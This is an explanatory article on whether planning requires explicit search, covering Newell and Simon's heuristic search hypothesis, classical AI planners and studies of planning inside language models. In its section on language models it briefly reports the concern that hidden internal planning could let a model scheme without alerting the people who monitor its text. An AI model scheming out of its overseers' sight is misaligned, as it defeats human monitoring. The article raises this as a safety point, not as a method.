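# Explicit search and lookahead as a necessary condition for planning

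## What the claim says

Planning means choosing actions in advance, usually in a particular order, that will lead from the present situation to a desired one. Many researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience hold that a system plans only if it explicitly simulates and compares sequences of actions before it acts, as a chess program tries out moves and replies before it picks a move. We will call this the search requirement. On this view, a system that arrives at the same actions by habit, by rule or from memory may behave sensibly, but it does not plan.

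The claim often enters as a definition, without much argument. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest expected value. A standard textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), describes planning as "a search over predicted states". But the same chapter uses the words "for instance" to introduce lookahead, which means working out what would follow from an action before taking it, as one way to produce a plan. Much of the dispute is about whether planning requires search and lookahead or whether they are one way to do it. The stronger view descends from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search.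 A prominent defender today is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that planning needs a model of the world and a search over possible actions.

### Three blocks on a table

Most of the vocabulary can be introduced with a small puzzle. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C sits on top of A. The task is to build a tower with A on B, B on C, and C on the table. Only a block with nothing on top of it can move, and it can go onto the table or onto another clear block. The shortest plan takes three moves, which put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. No shorter plan exists because none of the three blocks starts on the right surface, so each must move at least once.

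Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, uses a similar puzzle to define the standard terms. A *state* is one complete arrangement of the blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and these states, together with the moves between them, make up the *state space*. An *action* is a single move, and the *goal* is the finished tower. A *model* is whatever lets a system predict the result of an action. Geffner writes it as a function f(a, s), which gives the state that results from taking action a in state s. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state, where each action is possible when its turn comes.

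A *search tree* starts with the present arrangement and branches into the three arrangements that one move can produce: C on the table, C on B, or B on C. Each of these branches again. The tree holds ten sequences of two moves and 31 sequences of three, and one of the 31 ends in the tower. *Search* means generating candidates like these, whole or in part, and testing them until one will do. Trying every sequence quickly becomes impractical in larger problems. As Kuperwajs and colleagues note, N decisions with K options each give K^N sequences, so ten decisions with ten options each give ten billion.

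Search programs therefore use a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how good a state is or how far it is from the goal. One simple heuristic here counts the blocks that rest on the wrong thing. The count starts at three. Moving C to the table lowers it to two, but so does moving B onto C, which buries A under two blocks and has to be undone. The heuristic gives both moves the same score, but looking two moves ahead shows which is better. After C goes to the table, B can go onto C, which lowers the count to one, whereas after the bad opening the only legal move is to take B off again.

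A *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state, involves none of this when it is used. An example is a written list of the twelve unfinished arrangements with a move beside each.

Now take three systems that all output the shortest plan.

- The searcher uses its model to work out where each available move would lead, then continues from the results. When one line of moves ends in the tower, it outputs that line.
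- The rule-follower checks which blocks are well placed, meaning that they and everything beneath them already stand as in the finished tower. It puts a block onto another only when the lower one is well placed and the upper one belongs there, and otherwise it moves misplaced blocks to the table.
- The retriever keeps a file of old problems with their solutions. It finds this start and this goal in the file and reads out the three moves.

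Under the search requirement, only the searcher planned. All three systems produced the same output, so the output can't show which of them planned. Harder puzzles would tell the systems apart, but the one that planned would not necessarily do best. The rule-follower can handle fifty blocks, while a searcher without a good heuristic will fail on far fewer. The retriever will fail on the first problem missing from its file.

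### Five parts

The search requirement packs five conditions into one sentence:

1. **Simulation.** The system works out the results of actions it has not yet taken.
2. **Alternatives.** It does so for more than one sequence of actions.
3. **Comparison.** It ranks the sequences against each other, or tests them against the same goal.
4. **Dependence.** Its choice depends on how the comparison comes out.
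5. **Timing.** All this happens at *decision time*, the moment of choice, as opposed to earlier training, practice or computation.

Comparison has to include testing a line against a goal. Otherwise the definition of search would be useless, because it would exclude the searcher above, which stops at the first line that reaches the tower and never ranks two finished plans.

A system can fail any one of these conditions and still meet the others, sometimes in a slightly altered form. Suppose a system lists several action sequences and picks the one that has worked best in similar situations. It weighs alternatives at decision time and acts on the result, but it doesn't simulate, because it predicts nothing. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "model-free" system in human choice that also relies on how past actions turned out.

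A system can also lack alternatives. It might generate a single sequence of moves, run it through its model, and act if the sequence ends in the tower, or stay put if it doesn't. The choice depends on a real simulation, but the system never considers a second sequence. A system lacks comparison if it simulates twenty sequences and then makes whichever first move appeared most often, regardless of where the sequences ended.

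*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' choices depend on the lookahead they write out. The models played four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Many language models write a *reasoning trace*, or intermediate text, before they answer. From 9,696 such traces, the researchers extracted the moves and replies each model had considered and used them to predict its actual move. One formula carried values back from the deepest positions in the trace. A short-sighted formula scored only the positions one *ply* ahead, a ply being one move by one player. The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model in the analysis. When only one of the two formulas was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the other 512 times. So the models simulated several moves deep but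 mostly chose as if they had not. Both formulas still predicted better than a third that ignored the traces, so the first moves a model had considered did affect its choice. The analysis covered systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the current best, so the finding may not apply to newer ones.

The timing of the search is the easiest part of the claim to separate from the rest. A system could search overnight from each of the twelve unfinished arrangements, store the best move for each, and look up the answer in the morning. People seem to do something similar. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments in which simulation took place when a reward arrived or during rest between trials, as well as at the moment of choice.

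There is also statistical evidence that "planning" combines separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 questions about planning problems and found that two underlying abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. One covers single steps, such as whether B can go onto C now and what arrangement results. The other covers the space of possibilities, such as whether the tower can be reached from here at all and whether C must come off A in every plan that works. In the best-fitting statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. Larger language models with longer reasoning traces improved on single steps but hardly at all on the space of possibilities.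 The two abilities are inferred from answers and do not map neatly onto the five parts, but the results suggest that predicting one action well and surveying many sequences are separate abilities in practice as well as in theory.

### Necessary, sufficient, or just useful

The search requirement is the claim that a system cannot plan without searching. It differs from two related claims. The first is that search is sufficient for planning, so that whatever searches also plans. This is false on the broad definition of search, since a program that looks for the factors of a large number generates and tests candidates without planning anything. The second is that search is a good method, which plentiful evidence supports. Chen and colleagues had one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, play four-in-a-row at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it wrote out larger search trees and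 won more games. This is a reason to search when playing four-in-a-row, but it doesn't show whether a player who won without searching would have been planning.

Geffner notes that A*, a standard search algorithm, goes straight to the goal "with no search at all" when its heuristic is perfect. In the three-block example, this happens if the searcher replaces its crude count with a count of the blocks that are not well placed in the rule-follower's sense. Exactly one available move then lowers the count at every step, so the searcher never leaves the shortest path and behaves just as the rule-follower does. If planning requires search, then improving a planner's heuristic far enough turns it into something that does not plan, even though its plans have only got better. A defender can answer that the improved searcher still does a little search, because it tries each move one step ahead and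 compares the results. This reply works, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet than the example of a chess program suggests.

### Three readings of "explicit"

A good deal hangs on the word "explicit", which researchers use in at least three ways.

On the *written* reading, the simulation and comparison must appear in a form a person could read. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit if its representations are part of a language model's output, and implicit if they exist only in hidden activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to that output. A reasoning trace that goes through moves and replies is explicit in this sense.

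The *procedural* reading requires a separate procedure that enumerates options, such as a chess program's search routine, whether or not anybody can follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) applies a strict version to agents, meaning language models that act step by step in an environment. An agent counts as searching only if it constructs several competing actions or continuations at a decision point. Picking one item from a list of available actions does not qualify, and neither does trying something new after the first attempt has failed. But the same scheme treats search as one planning mode among several, alongside carrying out a fixed sequence and replanning after each step, so it rejects the search requirement by definition.

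A system can meet both the written and procedural readings. In one test condition, Huang and colleagues made language models keep four files (states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers) and work through them in a loop. Seven of the eight models that could run this setup were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The *internal* reading requires only that identifiable states inside the system represent future states and affect the choice, without readable text or a separate routine. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning along these lines for language models, which produce one *token* (a word or piece of a word) per *forward pass* (one run of the network). An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and must also shape the text before it so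 that the word fits. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model planning to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3, a family of language models from Alibaba, the researchers found internal features for the coming noun, and switching those features off made a correct "an" less likely.

Proponents have good reason to insist on cause and effect. An observer could easily read the next several numbers off the internals of a network that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody would say it plans.

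Loosening "explicit" in this way can loosen other parts of the requirement without anyone noticing. Hanna and Ameisen require a model to represent one future word and that representation to influence its output, but they don't require the model to consider a second candidate or compare candidates. A language model can therefore plan by their definition and still fail the search requirement, even if the search can be internal.

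### Why the question is open now

The choice of reading matters for language models, because the same behaviour counts as planning on one reading and not on another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared two models on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a different line ending in "habit". Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B also rhymed, with "a crunchy habit", but the researchers found nothing inside it that encoded the ending early and steered the words towards it. They concluded that Haiku plans and Gemma improvises. On the reading that requires written deliberation, neither model planned, because neither wrote any.

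Even when the claim is read as being about internal computation, researchers disagree about whether language models plan. Maar and colleagues altered activations at the end of a couplet's first line and found that both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They reported implicit planning in all 23 language models they tested, including Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen traced the circuits Qwen-3 uses to write couplets when its activations are not altered, and found that it seldom plans far ahead. They also point out that the answer matters for safety, because planning that doesn't appear in a language model's text could let it scheme without alerting the people who monitor that text. The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati argues that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, whatever its activations contain.

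## The heuristic search hypothesis of Newell and Simon

The view that planning requires search owes much of its authority to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s and shared the 1975 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. In their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, they proposed two hypotheses about intelligence, one about symbols and one about search.

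In their hypothesis about symbols, Newell and Simon proposed that being a *physical symbol system* is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, by which they meant intelligence as wide in scope as a human's. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures. It has processes that create, change, copy and destroy these structures, and a structure can stand for an object in the world or for a process that the machine can carry out. General-purpose computers fit this description, and Newell and Simon thought that people do too.

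The *heuristic search hypothesis* is about how such a system solves problems. Solutions are symbol structures, such as a proof or a list of moves, and the system finds one by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". The hypothesis doesn't mention planning. Newell and Simon use the word "necessary" in the hypothesis about symbols, not in this one, although they go on to argue that symbol systems have to search.

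### The argument from limited resources

Newell and Simon's argument starts from the definition that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. In the three-block puzzle, the test checks whether a sequence of moves ends in the tower, and the generator adds one legal move at a time.

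A test alone doesn't solve a problem. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. If somebody did, chess would no longer be a problem in this sense, because a problem exists only when the generator doesn't immediately produce a solution.

Newell and Simon consider only systems that can do a limited amount of processing in a given time, and so cannot explore every branch of a growing search tree at once. Such a system has to generate candidate solutions one after another, and it does better if it generates the promising ones early. It can do this only if the problem has a pattern it can detect. If solutions were scattered at random, no system could do better than another except by luck.

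Scarce resources explain why search has to be selective, but they do less to show that problem solving requires search, because that already follows from the definition. If solving a problem means generating candidates until one passes a test, anything that solves a problem has searched at least a little. The less a process has to do to count as search, the less this proves, and in the lecture's own examples it has to do very little.

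### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as a generalisation from about twenty years of building programs. The earliest was the Logic Theorist, which they designed in 1955 and 1956 with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Before the program ran on a computer, Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted out its parts by hand, as Moews and Shrager recount in *Executable Archaeology* (2026). A later version, run on a computer, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Moews repaired the 1956 code, which had probably never run on a computer, and the repaired program proved 40 of the same 52.

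The Logic Theorist works backwards from the theorem it is trying to prove. It first looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the target when other expressions replace its variables. For instance, "p implies (p or p)" follows from the axiom "q implies (p or q)" when p replaces q. If it finds none, the program looks for a statement from which the target would follow, and makes that statement a subproblem.

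One theorem in Moews's rerun says that if p is false, then "p or q" implies q. The program found an axiom for reordering the parts of an "or" statement, which reduced the task to showing that if "p or q" is true, then "not p" implies q. That statement was on its list of earlier theorems.

The program puts subproblems it cannot solve at once on a list and works through them in turn. This is search in the ordinary sense, since the program keeps several lines of attack open and can switch between them. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field written in 1960, Marvin Minsky described the program's basic organisation as "a nested set of searches through lists in memory".

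Minsky also reported the logician Hao Wang's objection that other mechanical methods could prove the same theorems with far less machine effort and, unlike the Logic Theorist, would eventually find a proof of any theorem that had one. Minsky replied that the program's designers were interested in how to solve hard problems in general and cared little about these particular theorems. That is a fair defence of the project, but given Wang's point, the program's success doesn't show that its kind of search was necessary for the task.

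The General Problem Solver, or GPS, followed in about 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon took many of its basic mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. GPS separates its general methods from the subject matter, so the same methods apply to logic, algebra or any other problem that the user can describe as a set of objects and operators that turn one object into another.

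The central method of GPS is *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the present object with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. In a small logic example that Minsky works through, GPS starts with "S and (not-P implies Q)" and has to reach "(Q or P) and S". Both expressions join two parts with "and", but S comes first in one and last in the other. For this difference of position, the table lists the rule that "A and B" can become "B and A". Applying the rule gives "(not-P implies Q) and S", which completes one step.

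In the next comparison, the left-hand part contains "implies" where the goal has "or", so a second rule changes the whole expression to "(P or Q) and S". The last step swaps P and Q.

If an operator doesn't fit the present object, GPS can take on the subgoal of making it fit, and if one method fails, it can try another. Here it did neither. It made three changes, all of them useful, and never developed an alternative sequence.

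### A search tree with one branch

Newell and Simon knew that search can be mere trial and error, and used the equation AX + B = CX + D as an example. One way to solve it is to generate numbers and substitute each for X. With 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on finds the answer on the fifth attempt, but the same method would run for ever if the answer were one third. Newell and Simon remarked that nobody would call such a generator intelligent.

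A better generator compares the equation with the form that the solution must have, which is X alone on the left and a number on the right. It subtracts the unwanted 2X on the right from both sides, leaving 3X + 3 = 15. Then it removes the unwanted 3, which gives 3X = 12, and divides by 3 to reach X = 4. Each step modifies the previous equation, using only changes that preserve the solution. The remaining difference from the target form determines which change comes next, which makes this a simple kind of means-ends analysis.

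Newell and Simon count solving the algebra problem as search, even though each expression leads to only one new expression and the search tree is therefore a single line. They concede that the example might seem "unusual, even pathological", since it involves a few trials and no errors. Another of their examples is linear programming, a family of problems such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of requirements. Solving one may take a great deal of computation, but every step leads towards the solution and the search never branches.

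The algebra procedure clearly lacks alternatives, one of the five parts of the search requirement. It follows a single line of steps and doesn't rank it against any other. It does compare its current expression with the target form, which is enough for the weakest version of comparison. It is hard to say whether it simulates anything, because in algebra working out the result of a step is the same as taking it.

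The rule-follower from the block puzzle does much the same thing. It finds a block that is out of place, makes the move its rules call for, and looks again. To write out a whole plan, it has to keep track of the arrangement after each move, so it generates and modifies symbol structures until one matches the goal. It therefore searches by the lecture's standard, although under the search requirement it was a standard example of a system that doesn't plan.

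The chess programs of the time sometimes searched trees with a million branches or more. Strong human players seldom explored more than a hundred branches, because they considered only a few moves at each point. Newell and Simon concluded that "amount of search is not a measure of the amount of intelligence". They argued that a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a lot of search. A system that knows enough about what to do "simply proceeds directly towards its goal".

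### Intelligence without much search

The lecture's section "Intelligence Without Much Search" describes three ways to search less. The most modest still depends on a tree search but reuses what the search has already found. Chess programs tended to rediscover the same fact at many points in the tree. Hans Berliner was then trying to trace a weakness back to the move that caused it, so that a program could predict the same weakness in every position that followed from that move.

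Recognition can even replace search. A chess master sees a familiar pattern on the board, and the pattern suggests a move. Newell and Simon estimated from experiments with chess players that master-level play may need around 50,000 patterns. They explained that a rare pattern can carry a lot of information if it is closely tied to the structure of the problem. They thought that knowing many patterns might be the key to intelligent behaviour in domains too irregular for simple mathematics, but admitted that researchers had very little experience with programs that relied on so much knowledge.

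The third way is to describe the problem differently. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. Removing two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares. To find out whether 31 tiles can cover them, a program could try every arrangement, which would take what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience". But the two removed corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles would need 31 of each. The covering is therefore impossible, and proving this requires no search through arrangements.

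Newell and Simon would have given "high marks for intelligence" to any system that found this argument, but they immediately wondered whether the search had only moved from the space of tilings to the space of ways to describe the board, since someone still had to think of counting colours. The doubt is reasonable, but it changes the claim. A person who already knows the colouring trick can settle the question at once, even for a board of a different size. If search is necessary only in the sense that somebody searched at some point, a system can meet the requirement without searching at decision time.

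### What the hypothesis lends to the search requirement

A defender of the search requirement might argue that finding a plan is a kind of problem solving, that symbol systems solve problems by search, and that every generally intelligent system is a symbol system, so every generally intelligent system plans by search. The argument is valid if "search" keeps the broad meaning it has in the lecture. But a system can search in that sense by following a single line of changes straight to the goal, as the algebra procedure does, so the conclusion does not support the idea that a planner must simulate several futures and compare them. If "search" means simulating and comparing several futures, the lecture contradicts the second premise, because linear programming and the algebra procedure both solve problems without it.

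The step from general intelligence to symbol systems has also become harder to judge. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts language models with classical programs that explicitly store and manipulate symbols. Language models represent information as vectors, or lists of numbers, yet even early ones solved school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. Newell and Simon might have replied that the written steps are symbol structures, so the system as a whole still counts as a symbol system. That reply covers models that write out their reasoning, but it is much less clear how it would apply to the internal planning for rhymes that researchers have reported in some models, where the model writes nothing before the line itself.

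Newell and Simon said that they had not derived the heuristic search hypothesis formally. They called it a "law of qualitative structure", a broad statement about what kind of thing to look for. Another of their examples of such a law was the germ theory of disease, which they noted is no less important for having many exceptions, since plenty of diseases have nothing to do with germs. A claim that search is necessary could not allow any exceptions. Some of the other laws they listed are closer to universal, such as the doctrine that all living things are made of cells, so the comparison doesn't settle how strictly they meant the one about search. But their evidence came mostly from programs that solved problems by searching, and such evidence can show that search is sufficient for a task but not that it is necessary.

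Generalisations of this kind can also fail. In the same lecture Newell and Simon judged that brute-force search had become a much less promising route to good chess, and called this an important empirical finding. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with the help of enormous searches.

Early researchers also distinguished planning from search. Minsky's survey treats the two under separate headings and presents planning as a way to avoid an otherwise hopeless search. If each step of a problem offers ten choices and the solution is 20 steps long, a blind search has 10^20 possibilities to consider. If a planner can first identify four intermediate goals, the problem splits into five searches of four steps each, with 10^4 possibilities per search and 50,000 in all. One way to find such goals is to solve a simplified version of the problem and use its solution as a guide. GPS had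 a planning method of this sort, separate from its means-ends analysis. The method ignored details such as the difference between "and" and "or" until it had an outline of the proof.

Minsky's planner still searches, both to find the outline and to fill it in, so this older usage doesn't show that planning is possible without search. But under the search requirement, a program that tries out long sequences of moves one after another is clearly planning, while Minsky would regard it as the sort of program that needs a planner.

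### When knowledge runs out

The lecture's best support for the search requirement is its account of the limits of knowledge. A system that knows enough goes straight to its goal, but in "terra incognita" it has to search a great deal before it finds its way again. Stored patterns, rules and clever descriptions all cover a limited range of problems. A chess master's 50,000 patterns don't help with a train timetable, and counting colours doesn't prove that a board with equal numbers of each colour can be tiled. Outside that range, a system has to generate possibilities and test them. Since people most need plans in new situations, a defender of the requirement can argue that planning consists of search when nothing about the situation is familiar.

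Current practice in automated planning fits this argument. According to *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), nearly all competitive planning programs treat planning as heuristic search, and the choice of heuristic largely determines which problems they can solve. These programs have to accept problems from domains their designers never saw, so they can't rely on a known route to the goal. The same paper also shows how some of the search can happen before a planner receives a problem. It describes an evolutionary search over heuristics written as short programs. A planner then used the resulting heuristics on new problems, where a good heuristic leaves less to search.

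The limits of knowledge are a strong reason to think that a planner able to cope with almost any problem must be able to search when its knowledge runs out. The search requirement is stronger, since it is met only if the planner searches every time it plans. A driver who knows the city may work out a route without considering a second one, and compare side streets only after reaching a closed road. Newell and Simon describe one system that behaves in both ways, depending on how much it knows, and they count both as solving problems.

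## State-space search and other ways of finding a plan in classical AI

Classical planning is the branch of AI that studies problems in which the planner knows the starting situation, every action has one predictable result, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. These assumptions let researchers define a planning problem exactly. Researchers have written many kinds of program to solve such problems, some of which simulate one future state after another, as the search requirement specifies, while others never do.

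### Stating the problem

Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, define a planning problem by a *state model* with six parts:

- a finite set of states S
- an initial state s₀
- a set of goal states
- the actions A(s) that are possible in each state s
- a transition function f(a, s), which is the model from the block puzzle
- a cost c(a, s) for each action, always greater than zero

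A solution is any plan that leads from s₀ to a goal state, and an optimal solution has the lowest total cost. If every action costs 1, an optimal solution is a shortest plan.

This definition specifies what counts as a solution but not how to find one. Bonet and Geffner describe searching through the states as one "possible way" of doing this. The transition function makes predictions, and Nau (2022) calls it a prediction function in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, but its role in the definition is to determine which plans are correct. The retriever in the block puzzle solved the problem without using this function.

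Most problems have far too many states to list. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a more compact notation, which they designed for a robot that moved around and rearranged objects. In the simplified version that later planners use, a state is a set of facts. The three-block puzzle starts with on(A, table), on(B, table), on(C, A), clear(B) and clear(C). The goal is also a set of facts: on(A, B), on(B, C) and on(C, table). Each action has three lists. For moving C from A to the table, they are:

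- preconditions: on(C, A), clear(C)
- add list: on(C, table), clear(A)
- delete list: on(C, A)

To predict an action's result, the planner removes the facts on the delete list from the current facts and adds those on the add list, so f(a, s) = s − Del(a) + Add(a). It assumes that all other facts stay the same, which saves a lot of work. Cordell Green's earlier system, which treated planning as proving a theorem, needed special axioms to establish that moving the robot left the boxes where they were.

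STRIPS was a search program, and its strategy came from the General Problem Solver. But Nilsson and Fikes conceded in a footnote that "many problems do not require search", because people can write specialised programs for them. They proposed treating such programs as additional actions, which a search could string together to solve harder problems.

### Searching through states

Breadth-first search is the simplest way to explore a state space. It generates every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on, skipping any state it has already reached. In the three-block puzzle it finds:

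- at the start, one state
- after one move, three states: all the blocks on the table, C on B, and a tower with B on C on A
- after two moves, five new states: A on B, A on C, B on A, B on C, and a tower with A on C on B
- after three moves, the four remaining towers, including the goal

That makes 13 states, compared with 45 nodes in the full search tree to the same depth, where arrangements repeat. The goal is in the last layer, so the search may generate all 13 states before it finds the tower.

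This approach soon becomes hopeless. *Classical Planning*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, gives the example of ten airports, each with five planes and 20 pieces of cargo. The task is to move all the cargo at one airport to another. An obvious 41-step plan is to load the 20 pieces onto one plane, fly it to the other airport and unload them. But a typical state allows about 2,000 actions, so the search tree has about 2000^41 nodes at that depth.

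*Best-first search* tries to avoid most of the tree. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored further, and always continues from the one with the lowest score. The score of a state n is

f(n) = g(n) + W · h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n, h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from n to the goal, and W is a constant of at least 1. When W is 1, this is the A* algorithm, which finds an optimal plan if h never overestimates. With a larger W and the same kind of heuristic, the plan costs at most W times the optimum. A larger W usually gets to the goal sooner but with a worse plan.

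A person can often supply the heuristic for a puzzle, but a general planner has to extract one from the problem description. A common method is to ignore the delete lists, which state what each action makes false. In this easier version of the problem, no action undoes progress. A block that moves is also still in its old place, and a clear block stays clear after another is placed on it. The length of the shortest plan for the easier problem serves as an estimate of the length for the real one.

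From the start of the three-block puzzle, the easier problem takes three moves, which happens to match the real puzzle. Moving C to the table first leaves two moves in the easier problem, while moving B onto C first leaves three. This heuristic therefore favors the right opening, whereas counting misplaced blocks gave both openings the same score. It still underestimates the bad opening, which really leaves four moves, because B has to come off C and later go back on. In the easier problem, B still counts as being on C after it moves off.

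Even the easier problem can take too long to solve exactly, so Bonet and Geffner's planner, HSP, approximates the answer. It gives each fact p a cost:

- cost(p) = 0 if p is already true
- otherwise, cost(p) = 1 + the total cost of the preconditions of the cheapest action that adds p

The heuristic is the sum of these costs over all the facts in the goal. For the three-block puzzle it is 4 at the start, one more than the three moves needed, because it counts the move of C twice, once to put C on the table and once to clear A. It is still lowest after the right first move, falling to 2 if C goes to the table and rising to 5 after either of the other two possible moves.

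HSP uses this heuristic in a simple search called hill climbing. In each state, it works out the result of every possible action and moves to the state with the lowest estimate, breaking ties at random. If the estimate fails to improve for too many steps, HSP starts again. It stores the states it has generated so that it doesn't return to them. On the three-block puzzle, the estimate falls at every step, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0, so HSP never has to restart.

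In the first round of the 1998 planning competition, HSP solved 82 of 140 problems. Of its three rivals, BLACKBOX and IPP each solved 63 and STAN solved 64. But HSP was often slower and often produced longer plans. In the second round, IPP solved 11 of 15 problems and HSP solved nine. Bonet and Geffner then replaced hill climbing with best-first search, setting W to 5, and the resulting planner, HSP2, was faster and more reliable.

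This success surprised researchers, who had mostly given up on searching forward through states. Bonet and Geffner remark that state-space search "has not been popular in planning", where researchers had preferred to divide problems into parts or search among partial plans. According to *Classical Planning*, researchers generally assumed from about 1961 to about 1998 that forward search was too inefficient to be practical. So for most of that time, most specialists avoided the method that many people now treat as the definition of planning.

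HSP also meets the search requirement less clearly than its reputation suggests. It simulates a long sequence of actions, but at each step it compares only the results of the next action. On an easy problem, it never chooses between sequences longer than one action. HSP2 meets the requirement more clearly because it keeps the alternatives and can return to them.

### Planners that do not step through states

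The three-block puzzle, known as the Sussman anomaly, is famous among planning researchers because planners that achieve one goal at a time can't solve it efficiently. *State-Space Planning*, a textbook chapter, shows how STRIPS solves an equivalent problem with containers and a crane. In terms of blocks, STRIPS clears A and puts it on B, takes A off again so that it can put B on C, and then puts A back on B. This takes five moves, but the best plan takes only three because it fits the step for one goal between the steps for the other. Difficulties like this led researchers to develop planners that search through plans instead of states.

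**Partial-order planning** starts with an empty plan and repairs its flaws. In the three-block puzzle, one flaw is that nothing puts A on B, so the planner adds that move. It adds another to put B on C. B has to be clear when it moves, so it must move before A is placed on it. A also has to be clear when it moves, so the planner adds a step moving C to the table. C can't move with B on top of it, so C must move before B. The plan is now complete and in the right order, although the planner added the final move first.

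This planner never worked out what the table would look like after the first move. It tracked which facts had to hold before certain actions and checked whether one action would spoil another. It therefore reasoned about consequences without simulating a sequence of states. If a repair fails, the planner backs up and tries another, so it does search through a space of unfinished plans.

*Classical Planning* lists the lack of an explicit representation of states as a disadvantage of partial-order planning, because it makes some computations awkward. After 2000, partial-order planners could no longer compete with forward search on standard problems. They remained in use for spacecraft and Mars rovers, partly because human operators found their plans easier to understand and check. Neither the lack of explicit states nor the weaker performance is a reason to deny that these systems plan.

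*Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) introduced **Graphplan**, which looks ahead without separating one possible future from another. It builds a graph in levels. The first level holds the facts that are true at the start, the next holds the actions those facts allow, the next holds every fact that could be true afterwards, and so on. In the three-block puzzle, the second level of facts includes C on A, C on B and C on the table, although no arrangement of the blocks makes all three true. Graphplan records which pairs of facts or actions cannot occur together, and passes these conflicts on from level to level.

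When all the goal facts appear at some level with no recorded conflict between them, Graphplan searches backwards for a set of compatible actions that achieves them. It then does the same for the preconditions of those actions, and continues until it reaches the start. For the three-block puzzle, the recorded conflicts rule out every plan of one or two steps before this search begins. Graphplan searches through sets of subgoals at particular times. It represents future states only as loosely specified possibilities, which the search narrows down.

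Bonet and Geffner point out that Graphplan is nevertheless a kind of heuristic search. The level at which a set of facts first appears without conflict is an estimate of how many steps it takes to achieve them, and the backward search uses this estimate to rule out branches that can't succeed. This weakens the claim that Graphplan plans without search, but it doesn't show that Graphplan simulates alternative courses of action one at a time.

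**Planning as satisfiability** turns the problem into one logical formula. The planner fixes a number of time steps and creates statements such as "A is on B at time 3", each of which can be true or false. It then adds the constraints that the starting facts hold at the first step, the goal facts hold at the last, no block is in two places at once, and every change has a possible cause. An assignment of true and false that satisfies all the constraints describes a working plan. If none exists, the planner can try a different number of steps.

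Kautz and Selman (1996) gave such formulas to general-purpose solvers without marking which statements were goals and which were actions. One solver, Walksat, starts from a random assignment and keeps changing individual values to repair violated constraints. It may therefore settle the end of the plan before the beginning, and most of the histories it passes through are impossible, with blocks that jump or vanish. On one problem with 19 blocks, Walksat found a plan of the shortest possible length, 36 moves, in about 16 minutes, while Graphplan had found nothing after ten hours.

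In one version of the method, Kautz and Selman left the actions out of the formula, so the solver returned only a sequence of states. A simple procedure then filled in the actions that lead from each state to the next. This planner represents every future state in full, but it doesn't derive any of them by simulating an action.

**Hierarchical planning** starts with a task instead of a goal. The planner has a library of methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones, and it keeps applying them until only basic actions remain. One method might break "build the tower" into "put C on the table", "put B on C" and "put A on B", and another might break "put B on C" into clearing both blocks and moving B. The structure of tasks and subtasks is called a *hierarchical task network*. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) traces one early system, NOAH, back to ABSTRIPS, which planned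 at several levels of detail, and HACKER, which corrected plans whose steps interfered with each other.

Here the planner searches over which method to use for each task and how to order the resulting subtasks. Whether it represents future states depends on its design. NOAH worked with partly ordered plans and did not need complete states. SHOP, from the late 1990s, chooses steps in the order they will happen and updates a description of the state after each one. If the library has only one method for each task, the planner has nothing left to search and just expands the task into a list of actions.

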